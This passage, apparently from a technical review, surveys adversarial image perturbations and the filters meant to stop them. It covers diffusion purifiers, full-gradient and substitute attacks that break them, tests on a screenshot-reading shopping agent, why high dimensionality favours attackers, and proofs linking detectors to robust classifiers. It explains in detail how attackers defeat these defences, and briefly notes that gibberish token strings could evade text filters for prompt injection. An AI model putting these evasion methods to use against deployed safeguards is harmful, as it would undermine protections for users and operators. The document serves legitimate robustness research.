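Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.9 and colour values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models. A perturbation of 8/255 on a 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.063 on this scale. The noising step shrinks it to 0.060 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. The model then has to rebuild the fine detail, relying heavily on what it learned from ordinary images.

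More noise hides the perturbation better. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as noise increases. But the theorem does not guarantee that the rebuilt image will belong to the right class. With too much noise, the model may rebuild an image of a cat as a realistic image of a dog.

Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off on an agent that shops from screenshots. Each page shows five products, and the agent must pick the one the user asked for. The attacker, who doesn't know about the purifier, alters the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose it. With no filter, the attack worked on 43 of 60 pages. The noise level in the table is a fraction of the full noising process.

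| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

The lowest level leaves the perturbation almost intact. Above 0.2, the agent's accuracy on clean pages keeps falling, with little or no gain under attack, although 60 pages are too few to rank the last three levels reliably.

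A purifier called SSNI estimates a noise level for each input, so that it adds more noise only when an image seems to need it. Its accuracy under attack was 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount. When Lin and colleagues added a smooth perturbation to the photograph, SSNI's estimate rose by only about 1%, which shows that a purifier that has to recognise the attack first can fail in the same way as a detector.

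### Why early robustness figures were too high

DiffPure, an influential diffusion purifier from 2022, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It was tested against an attack that had full knowledge of the system but used approximate gradients. Software normally computes a gradient by storing the intermediate results of every layer and working backwards through them. A diffusion purifier may run a large network a hundred times or more, so the stored results quickly exceed a graphics processor's memory.

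Identity gradients need little memory, but they work poorly for diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares what several purifiers do to a clean image. Smoothing and JPEG change the image little, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. An identity gradient ignores those changes, so it can point the attacker in the wrong direction.

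Randomness makes the attacker's job harder still, as it does with the dropout detector. The attacker can again average over several random versions, this time by taking the mean gradient over K runs of the purifier:

(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ ℓ(f(g(x; ωₖ)), y)

where ωₖ stands for the random numbers in run k. Researchers call this expectation over transformation, and often use 20 runs for every step of the attack.

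Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, combine this averaging with exact gradients. Their method, gradient checkpointing, saves memory by repeating some of the computation:

1. Run the purifier and save only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Take the last step and recompute it from the saved image, this time keeping the network's intermediate results.
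3. Work out how the loss depends on the image that entered this step, then discard the intermediate results.
4. Do the same for the step before, and continue back to the original input.

The chain rule links the steps:

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ

The graphics processor holds only one step's intermediate results in memory at a time, so purifiers with more steps do not need more memory, but the computation takes about twice as long. In a test on a purifier with up to 1,500 steps, the ordinary method ran out of memory after 150 steps.

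The table gives accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Both attacks average over 20 runs. The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 small random steps towards images to which its model assigns a higher probability.

| Purifier | No attack | Identity gradients | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| A second diffusion purifier | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based purifier | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

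An attack using exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy with one classifier to 22% on 100 ImageNet photographs with perturbations of up to 4/255, about half the 40.9% its developers had reported. Diffusion purifiers still provide some protection, since an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier had zero accuracy at 8/255 in Hou and Liu's tests.

Poor evaluation can also make a purifier look weaker than it is. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, reportedly cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and averaged the classifier's output over 50 runs of the purifier for each image, accuracy was 61.6%. If an evaluator counts an image as broken when any single run fails, some of the attack's apparent successes come from unlucky random draws in the purifier. Those draws still matter in practice if an operator purifies each image only once and lets the attacker resubmit it.

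Much of the remaining protection depends on the attacker being unable to predict the noise. Hoang and colleagues cite tests in which two diffusion purifiers kept only 16.8% and 5.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the random numbers in advance.

### Attacking a purifier through a substitute

Wang and colleagues tested whether keeping the choice of purifier secret protects the classifier behind it. Their attacker has the classifier's parameters but no access to the purifier. The attacker puts a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps in front of the same classifier, computes the perturbation on that pair, and sends the perturbed image to the real system. Each perturbation took 2.3 minutes to compute.

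The table shows how often attacks succeeded on ImageNet-style photographs at 4/255, so lower figures are better for the defender.

| Purifier in use | Filter-unaware attack | Substitute, identity gradients | Substitute, true gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging of neighbouring pixels | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

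Across the study's eight purifiers, the attack with true gradients succeeded 79.5% of the time on average. When an attack uses a substitute instead, its success depends on which one. Perturbations computed through simple pixel averaging fooled the system with DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, probably because they relied on detail that DiffPure removes.

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to a similarity between purifiers. They added random changes to images and recorded which parts of each purifier's output still varied. These parts overlapped for every pair of purifiers they compared, including pairs that work on quite different principles. They also found that purifiers rarely restore the original image. More often, a purifier smooths a region into the same result whatever the perturbation was. The attacker can concentrate on the regions where this does not happen.

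### Recent claims of higher robustness

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, report some of the better recent results under a demanding attack. Their purifier uses a model that hides some patches of an image and rebuilds them from the visible ones. On a clean image, the model relies mainly on nearby or similar patches. A perturbation makes it draw on distant, unrelated ones, so it rebuilds the hidden patches badly. The purifier therefore changes the image in small steps that reduce the reconstruction error:

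xₛ = xₛ₋₁ − λ · sign(∇ₓ L_rec(xₛ₋₁))

L_rec is the reconstruction error and λ is the step size. This is the same procedure as a PGD attack, except that the defender chooses the objective. The best version uses a diffusion model trained on partly hidden images and fine-tuned with the classifier's loss.

On CIFAR-10, this version correctly labelled 93.11% of clean images and 62.13% of attacked images at 8/255. On ImageNet, with attacks at 4/255, the figures were 79.52% and 36.87%. The attack used exact gradients and took 200 steps, averaging over 20 runs at each step. With identity gradients instead, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would have appeared to be 85.41%.

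The true robustness may still be lower than 62.13%. Like rounding in JPEG, the sign function in the purifier's steps has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so an exact gradient does not capture how the purifier's corrections respond to the attacker's changes. Using a smooth approximation of the steps might make the attack stronger, as it did against JPEG.

Dou and colleagues also claim that their purifier outperforms adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it kept 75.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.35% for an adversarially trained classifier of the same size. But their own 200-step attack, which is stronger against the purifier, reduced its accuracy to 62.13%, slightly below the adversarially trained classifier's score.

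Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255, also under AutoAttack. Their purifier, NADD, adds more noise than earlier ones and steers the result into a ring around the incoming image, close enough to keep the content but far enough to lose the perturbation. AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of AMRM-Pure, so NADD's figure needs to be confirmed with other attacks.

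PurSAMERE, the purifier from Hoang and colleagues, scores higher on CIFAR-10, at 69.08% for 8/255 perturbations, but only against attacks that use identity gradients. It searches near the incoming image for a version that its model can reconstruct well from noisy copies. Widening the search from an L2 distance of 2 to 3 raised accuracy under attack from 48.17% to 69.08% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.18% to 85.68%. Identity gradients made DiffPure look twice as robust as it was, so this score doesn't show how well PurSAMERE would withstand a better attack.

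### Purifiers for agents that read screenshots

Most tests of purifiers use small pictures of single objects, but an agent may read a full web page where its decision depends on one photograph or a few words. Lin and colleagues tested purifiers on the shopping pages described above and on photographs paired with questions about the text in them.

Lin and colleagues' main purifier, DC-4, adds noise at level 0.4 to the parts of the page that most strongly activate the agent's model and 0.2 elsewhere, then removes the noise in four steps. It lowered accuracy on clean shopping pages by 3.0 points. They compared it with JPEG compression, random noise and coarser colour values, each set to lower clean accuracy by no more than DC-4 did. The attacker did not know about the filter but had prepared the perturbation to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur, as it might have to on a real website.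 Under this attack, DC-4 kept accuracy at 85.0%, while the simple methods kept it at 40.0% at most. The perturbation budget of 64/255 is large enough to see, but two annotators could still recognise the products as well as in clean photographs.

A second test gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and gradients through every step of the diffusion purifiers.

| Filter | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Filter-unaware attacks | Adaptive attack |
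|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The filter-unaware column uses a wider set of attacks than the first test. DC-4 scores slightly higher here, but a 2.5-point difference on 60 pages is too small to mean much.

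The adaptive attack removed most of JPEG's protection but only about a third of DC-4's accuracy. The accuracies measured under attack are upper bounds, and the attack ran for only 60 steps. When Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 of the pages, accuracy fell from 95% to 80% with the fixed noise level and from 97.5% to 95% with DC-4. They did not run this check on the version with more noise, whose 80.8% accuracy is the most impressive result in the table.

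The diffusion model works on squares of 256 by 256 pixels, so many purifiers shrink the whole input to fit. On the photographs with text, shrinking lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points, mainly because small letters became unreadable. DC-4 instead divides the image into overlapping squares at full resolution, which lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points. Part of the difference arises because DC-4 took a majority vote over 20 purified copies, while the version that shrinks the image used eight. When DC-4 averaged the scores of only four copies, clean accuracy fell by 10.8 points.

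Purifying only the product photographs, with the stronger version of DC-4, reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page. The agent bases its choice on those photographs, so the purifier has to alter the pixels the agent uses.

### The price of purification

JPEG and smoothing take almost no time, but diffusion can be slow. Räber and colleagues report that classifying 100 images took half a second, compressing them with CRDR took another 1.5 seconds, and a diffusion purifier from 2023 took more than an hour. Some newer designs are much faster. Nguyen and colleagues measured 1.08 seconds per ImageNet photograph for NADD and 46.98 seconds for the previous best method on the same processor. AMRM-Pure, however, takes more than twice as long as DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

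Repeated runs add to the computing time. DC-4 takes 1.41 seconds to make one purified copy of a photograph with text, so the 20 copies used to keep its loss of clean accuracy low would take about 28 seconds if made one after another. DiffPure also needs repeated runs to reach its best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was about 89% with a single purified copy and 93.3% when Du and colleagues averaged over 50, compared with 95.1% for the classifier alone.

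A diffusion purifier stops most attacks designed without knowledge of the filter, and some adaptive ones. It requires no change to the protected model, so it is useful to an operator who cannot retrain that model. If retraining is possible, adversarial training usually gives more protection. The best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 75.28% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 without a purifier. Combining the two methods can lower accuracy, as it did for all 11 leading RobustBench models that Räber and colleagues tested with CRDR in front.

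## Why the number of input values matters

A small photograph consists of thousands of numbers, and an attacker who changes each one slightly can make the tiny effects add up to a large change in the network's output. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation of adversarial examples when they introduced the fast gradient sign method. It accounts for much of the trouble filters have with perturbed images, but later experiments show that the number of values cannot be the only cause.

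### How small changes add up

Take a model that computes a weighted sum, Σ wᵢxᵢ, and chooses between two labels by its sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. If no value may move by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by giving every δᵢ the same sign as its weight. With n values and weights of average size m, the score then rises by

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = εmn

Random noise of the same strength changes the total far less than an attack does. If each value goes up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel. When all weights have magnitude m, the standard deviation of the total change is εm√n, so the attacker's change is √n times larger than this. The table uses ε = 8/255.

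| Input | Values (n) | Shift from aligned changes | Typical shift from random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 25m | 0.9m | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 96m | 1.7m | 55 |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4,722m | 12m | 388 |

Suppose the largest of these images has a score of 1,000m. Random noise would need a fluctuation of about 82 standard deviations to change the label, which will practically never happen. Aligned changes need an ε of only 1,000/150,528, which is less than two of the 255 steps in a colour value.

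The fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, which is a model of this kind. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed with an ε of 0.25, though people can still read the perturbed digits easily.

The argument depends on how large the clean score is. The smallest ε that changes the label is |Σ wᵢxᵢ| / Σ|wᵢ|, so extra values help the attacker only if the clean score grows more slowly than the sum of the absolute weights. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) raises this objection, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) likewise says that small perturbations succeed only when the clean score is small compared with the weights. For example, repeating every pixel four times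 multiplies both the clean score and the sum of the absolute weights by four, which leaves the required ε unchanged.

Real networks are also not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are markedly non-linear even within a small perturbation of an image, and more so in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The formula therefore can't predict how much perturbation a deep network will withstand. PGD doesn't depend on this prediction, because it recomputes the gradient after every step and requires only that the small effects keep accumulating.

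For the 62 rules of the SQL injection detectors, √n is about 8. This reflects how much smaller the input is, but it doesn't measure the detectors' robustness, because a rule either matches or doesn't, and an attacker can't change its value by ε.

### Room to evade the detector too

The same arithmetic explains why adding a detector weakens the attack so little. Let a be the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, b the direction in which the detector's score grows fastest, and ρ the cosine of the angle between them. If both models are roughly linear near the image, an attacker with an L2 budget can keep the perturbation perpendicular to b. The detector's score then does not change, and the attack keeps a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of its effect on the classifier.

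Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical ρ of 0.018, so the attacker would lose about 0.02% of the effect. A detector trained on attacks will have a direction much closer to the classifier's, but even at a ρ of 0.5 the attacker keeps 87% of the effect. Carlini and Wagner needed 34% larger perturbations against the detector on an inner layer, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.67. Ten detectors would rule out at most ten of the 3,072 independent directions. To stop the attack, a detector's score has to rise along every direction that fools the classifier.

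### Why sampled attacks leave gaps

Randomly sampling perturbations can't produce a training set large enough that any new perturbation will resemble one in it. Among a million random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the closest to a given attack has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it, and a trillion samples would raise this to about 0.13. In 62 dimensions, a million samples would include one with a cosine above 0.5.

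Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on noisy images protects an MNIST classifier from attack, again with an ε of 0.25. An ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of attacked digits. The error rate was 86.2% after training with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε. Training on attacks computed from the gradient reduced it to 17.9%, though only against the single-step attack used in training.

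Another experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues comes closer to training a detector. An ordinary digit classifier gave 98.35% of pure noise images a probability above 50% of being some digit. The researchers trained a network that never made this mistake on random noise, but a single gradient step could still turn a noise image into one that the network mistook for a digit.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) argue in *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks* that training on attacks is inherently limited because a network may have infinitely many blind spots. An infinite number of blind spots doesn't prove this, since there are also infinitely many ways to write a 3, and networks learn to read them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that attacks fill broad regions instead of isolated points, because a perturbation works in any direction that overlaps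 enough with the gradient. Training a filter on one attack can therefore help it handle many similar ones. But an attacker who finds one region blocked can search thousands of other dimensions, and the defender's samples provide little information about those.

### What geometry can prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that adversarial examples must exist in high dimensions. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills a substantial share of the space.

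In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere it is on. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But a gradient search that stayed on the sphere, so that the true label could not change, found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

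They also proved a limit that holds for every model. If a model mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about two in a million. With 50,000 dimensions and the same 1%, it falls to 0.01.

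This is a problem for detectors of unusual inputs, at least on the spheres. The misclassified points lie on the same sphere as the ordinary data, and most of them are close to a correctly labelled point. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples there have no feature that a detector could use to identify them.

The limit does not apply directly to real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covers 1% of the digits but lies an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of only 1.3. Its mistakes are much closer than its error rate requires, so a better network could be far more robust without being more accurate.

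Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem about images with values between 0 and 1, for any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected a slip in the formula. A random image from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

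1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, which is 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over all possible images. In that case, at least 99.3% of images are within a distance of 1 of a wrong label, however many input values each image has. Opposite corners of the space are 55 apart for CIFAR-10 and 388 apart for the larger images, so a distance of 1 becomes tiny relative to the space as the number of values grows.

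But images spread evenly over all possibilities would look like static. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume occupied by real classes of seeds, food and AI-generated pictures, and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of values grows. U is then so large that the theorem's lower bound on the probability falls below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. No class had enough images, so their estimates depend on tens of thousands of altered copies of the original pictures, but U is too far above the useful range for this to matter much. The theorem is also uninformative about an L-infinity budget of 8/255, even when U is 1.

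Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier could avoid the theorem's limits by answering "don't know" to most possible images, which a detector allows. An attacker could still alter ordinary images so that the service rejects them.

Daniely (2025) proves in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that various untrained convolutional networks, with random weights, have adversarial examples. Flawed training data therefore can't be the only source of adversarial examples.

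### Data requirements and fragile features

Training is still part of the explanation, because learning to resist perturbations can take more examples than learning to label clean inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues show this for a simple model of the data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each input is yθ plus random noise with standard deviation σ, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and θ is a fixed pattern of n values.

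Suppose every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the classifier's weights are the average of N training examples, each multiplied by its label. Each weight then differs from the corresponding entry of θ by an error of about σ/√N. On a clean input, θ contributes about n to the score, and the errors mostly cancel because their signs are random. An attacker can choose the sign of every change to match the error in the corresponding weight, so the errors contribute roughly εnσ/√N to the score. The classifier withstands this only if N is larger than about ε²σ².

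Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to the fourth root of n, and at that noise level one training example is still enough for good accuracy on clean inputs. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows in proportion to √n, as the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) also explain. Going from CIFAR-10 to images of 224 by 224 pixels would multiply that number by seven. This rate may not apply to photographs, because they are not a fixed pattern plus noise. But the example shows how weights can be accurate enough for ordinary inputs and still contain thousands of small errors that an attacker can exploit.

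Some of what an attacker exploits may be useful information rather than error. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label but are too fragile for people to notice or use. They altered images slightly so that a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. A picture of a ship might be labelled "cat" because it now contained faint patterns that the first network associated with cats. The new network still learned to classify unaltered images, so the patterns must also occur in real pictures of cats.

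If the faint patterns an attack adds also occur in real photos of cats, a detector can't simply flag them, because it would flag the real photos too. It would have to detect that the patterns don't match the visible object, which requires recognising the object reliably.

Other researchers dispute how general this account is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful outside the kind of supervised training that produced them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no predictive pattern and instead exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights. A detector could flag those examples without rejecting real cats, but retraining the protected model may replace the old blind spots with new ones.

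### Is dimension to blame?

If the number of values were the main problem, a filter could solve it by discarding most of them. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence by Bhagoji and colleagues that does this with principal component analysis, keeping only the patterns along which the digits vary most. They trained 26 networks, each on between 9 and 784 components. The network with 25 components was the hardest to attack, and the perturbation needed to fool it was nearly three times as large as for the network with all 784.

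Even so, the 25-component network was easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network, and less accurate. It was fully connected, so it ignored which pixels are neighbours. To separate the effect of this design from that of the number of components, Carlini and Wagner projected digits onto a few components, turned them back into images and trained a convolutional network on those. That network was no more robust than one trained on the original digits, so the network's design mattered more than the number of components.

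Shafahi and colleagues instead enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible classifier for the enlarged digits is exactly as robust as the best one for the originals if the L2 perturbation budget grows with the image. Ordinarily trained classifiers were more fragile on the larger digits, but adversarially trained ones were about as robust as on the originals, consistent with the theorem. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10's photographs.

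Unlike enlarged digits, real photographs contain more detail at a higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore shrank the same high-resolution pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, each on one size. They measured the mean squared change per value at which 90% of attacks succeed. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell as the pictures got larger, by a factor of about 6 on food pictures, 15 on seed pictures and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures labelled with the generator that made them.

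The largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest. The mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39 if the required L2 distance had stayed the same, and it would not have fallen at all if extra values made no difference. The measured decreases were between these two. The decrease was largest for the task that probably depends most on faint traces, which larger pictures preserve more of. Some of the effect may therefore come from the kind of detail that a larger picture adds, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle the cause.

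Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compare the number of dimensions in which natural images vary with the number in which a network's accepted images vary. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident of a class. They then counted dimensions from the variances λᵢ of the resulting images along their principal components:

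(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

This measure equals n if the images vary equally in all n directions and 1 if they vary in only one. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. For CLIP at 224 by 224 pixels, with a similarity threshold instead of a confidence level, it was more than 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, even when the text was gibberish.

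Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower counts, down to about 250. This supports the idea that a robust model must ignore most directions in which natural images don't vary. But the method may produce part of the correlation, because when a network is easy to fool, the search stops close to its random starting points and the final images are still spread in nearly every direction.

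### The freedom to change every value

People see the same pixels as a network and usually classify perturbed images correctly, so having many input values does not make the task impossible. The comparison somewhat favors people, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and run PGD against it.

Some other inputs have as many values as an image but are harder to attack. The malware records that Simonetto and colleagues used had about eight times as many fields as a CIFAR-10 image has values, but most attacks failed because so few changes were valid. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values that the attacker can set freely, but a defender can remove them all with one mask.

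Long texts also have many input values, but an attacker can't change every word by 3%, and a prompt injection usually has to contain words that convey an instruction. These limits protect text filters less if the attacker can use any string of characters. Salvatore and colleagues expect that exponentially many meaningless sequences lead a language model to the same next word, and they note that attackers can use them. For a text filter that looks for readable instructions, such a sequence would be more like a pixel perturbation.

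Because images have so many input values, changes too small to see can have a large total effect, random samples miss the harmful directions, and having to keep one more score low is only a minor obstacle for an attacker. This holds only if the attacker can adjust the values independently and the model responds to the adjustments. Pixel perturbations meet both conditions almost perfectly. A filter can't restrict what the attacker does to the pixels, so it has to respond correctly to every small change within the perturbation budget, as a robust classifier would.

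## What has been proved about the limits of filters

Rejecting perturbed images is not much easier than labeling them correctly, if computing time is ignored. Tramèr (2022) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* by showing that anyone with a detector that withstands perturbations up to ε can build a classifier that withstands perturbations up to ε/2, though the classifier would be far too slow to use. A later theorem about language models takes computing time into account, and shows that a filter much faster than the model cannot distinguish some hostile prompts from harmless ones.

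### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr treats the detector and the protected model as one function F, which returns either a label or "reject". F is robust at distance ε on an image x with true label y if it meets two conditions:

- F gives the clean image its correct label, so F(x) = y.
- For every image x̂ within distance ε of x, F returns either y or "reject".

Under the first condition, a false alarm on a clean image counts as a failure, just as a missed attack does, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything. A classifier C can't reject inputs, so it is robust at distance ε only if C(x̂) = y for every x̂ within that distance of x, including x itself.

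The theorem says that if F is robust at distance ε on some share of images, there is a classifier C that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share. C also labels at least as many clean images correctly as F does. It works as follows:

1. Run F on the incoming image x̂. If F returns a label, return that label.
2. If F rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that F accepts, and return its label.
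3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take a clean image x on which F is robust, and suppose an attacker has moved it by at most ε/2 to x̂. If F accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If F rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and F accepts it. The search may find a different image x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far that image can be from x:

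d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

F accepts x′, and it correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x. C therefore always returns the correct label.

A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose each input is a single number, with clean inputs at 0 for class A and at 10 for class B. The detector labels inputs from −1 to 1 as A and inputs from 9 to 11 as B, and rejects everything else. It withstands changes of up to 8, because an input that starts at 0 can then reach only 8, and the range for B starts at 9.

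If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within a distance of 4, from 0 to 8. The only accepted inputs there lie between 0 and 1 and have the label A, so it correctly returns A. If the attacker moves the input to 5 instead, the search runs from 1 to 9 and finds accepted inputs of both classes. No classifier can withstand changes of 5, because the attacker can then move both clean inputs to the same point. The classifier must mislabel one of them, whereas a detector can reject both.

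Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. If a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Any proof that robust classifiers need a certain amount of data therefore applies to detectors too, at twice the perturbation budget. This includes the result by Schmidt and colleagues from the previous section. Proofs that a robust classifier is hard to compute do not apply to detectors, because the construction is itself slow.

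### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proves the theorem's converse by turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector labels the incoming image x̂ and then checks the label of every image within ε/2 of x̂. If any of these labels differs from the label of x̂, the detector rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the label.

To fool this detector, an attacker has to find an x̂ within ε of a clean image x such that everything within ε/2 of x̂ has the same wrong label. But the point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, and a classifier that is robust on x labels that point correctly. The attack therefore fails on every image for which the classifier is robust. (A halfway point always exists for the L2 and L-infinity distances, though not for every possible measure of distance.)

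This direction reduces clean accuracy. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the classifier answers A below 5 and B from 5 upwards. With a search distance of 4, the detector accepts inputs below 1 as A and inputs from 9 upwards as B, and rejects the rest. If the example also includes a clean input of class A at 3, the classifier labels it correctly, but the detector rejects it because an input at 7, which is within the search distance, would get the label B.

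In general, the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. If the best RobustBench model really has a robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the converse gives a detector that is robust on 75.28% of the images at 16/255. But the detector would also reject or mislabel about a quarter of clean images, while the model itself mislabels 6.4% of them.

Checking every nearby image is impractical in this direction too, but certified classifiers offer a usable approximation. They come with a method that tries to prove that no perturbation within a given distance changes the label. A detector can reject any image for which the proof fails, although it will reject some images unnecessarily.

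Certified results for CIFAR-10 closely match the factor of two. Tramèr compares a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at a budget of 4/255 to a separately developed detector with 37% at 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, the classifier has 33% and the detector has 32%.

### Checking published claims

The theorem lets researchers judge a detector's claimed robustness without attacking it, by working out what classifier the claim implies and comparing it with the best known one. In Tramèr's example, a claim that a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier known in 2021 without extra training data had about 79%. A purifier needs no conversion, because it already forms a classifier together with the model it protects.

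Most papers report a false-positive rate and a share of missed attacks instead of robustness as defined above. Tramèr adds these two rates to the protected model's error rate on clean images to get an upper limit on the share of failures. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false-positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and protected a model with a 5% error rate. These add up to 44%, so if the reported rates are accurate, the detector is robust on at least 56% of images.

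Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any then known. The exceptions were the detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. The table shows these two and five others, including those by Raghuram and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues.

| Detector | Images | Claimed budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier in the comparison |
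|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | 0.5 (L-infinity) | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L-infinity) | at least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (L-infinity) | at least 76% | 30% |
| Jha | ImageNet | 2/255 (L-infinity) | at least 30% | 55% |

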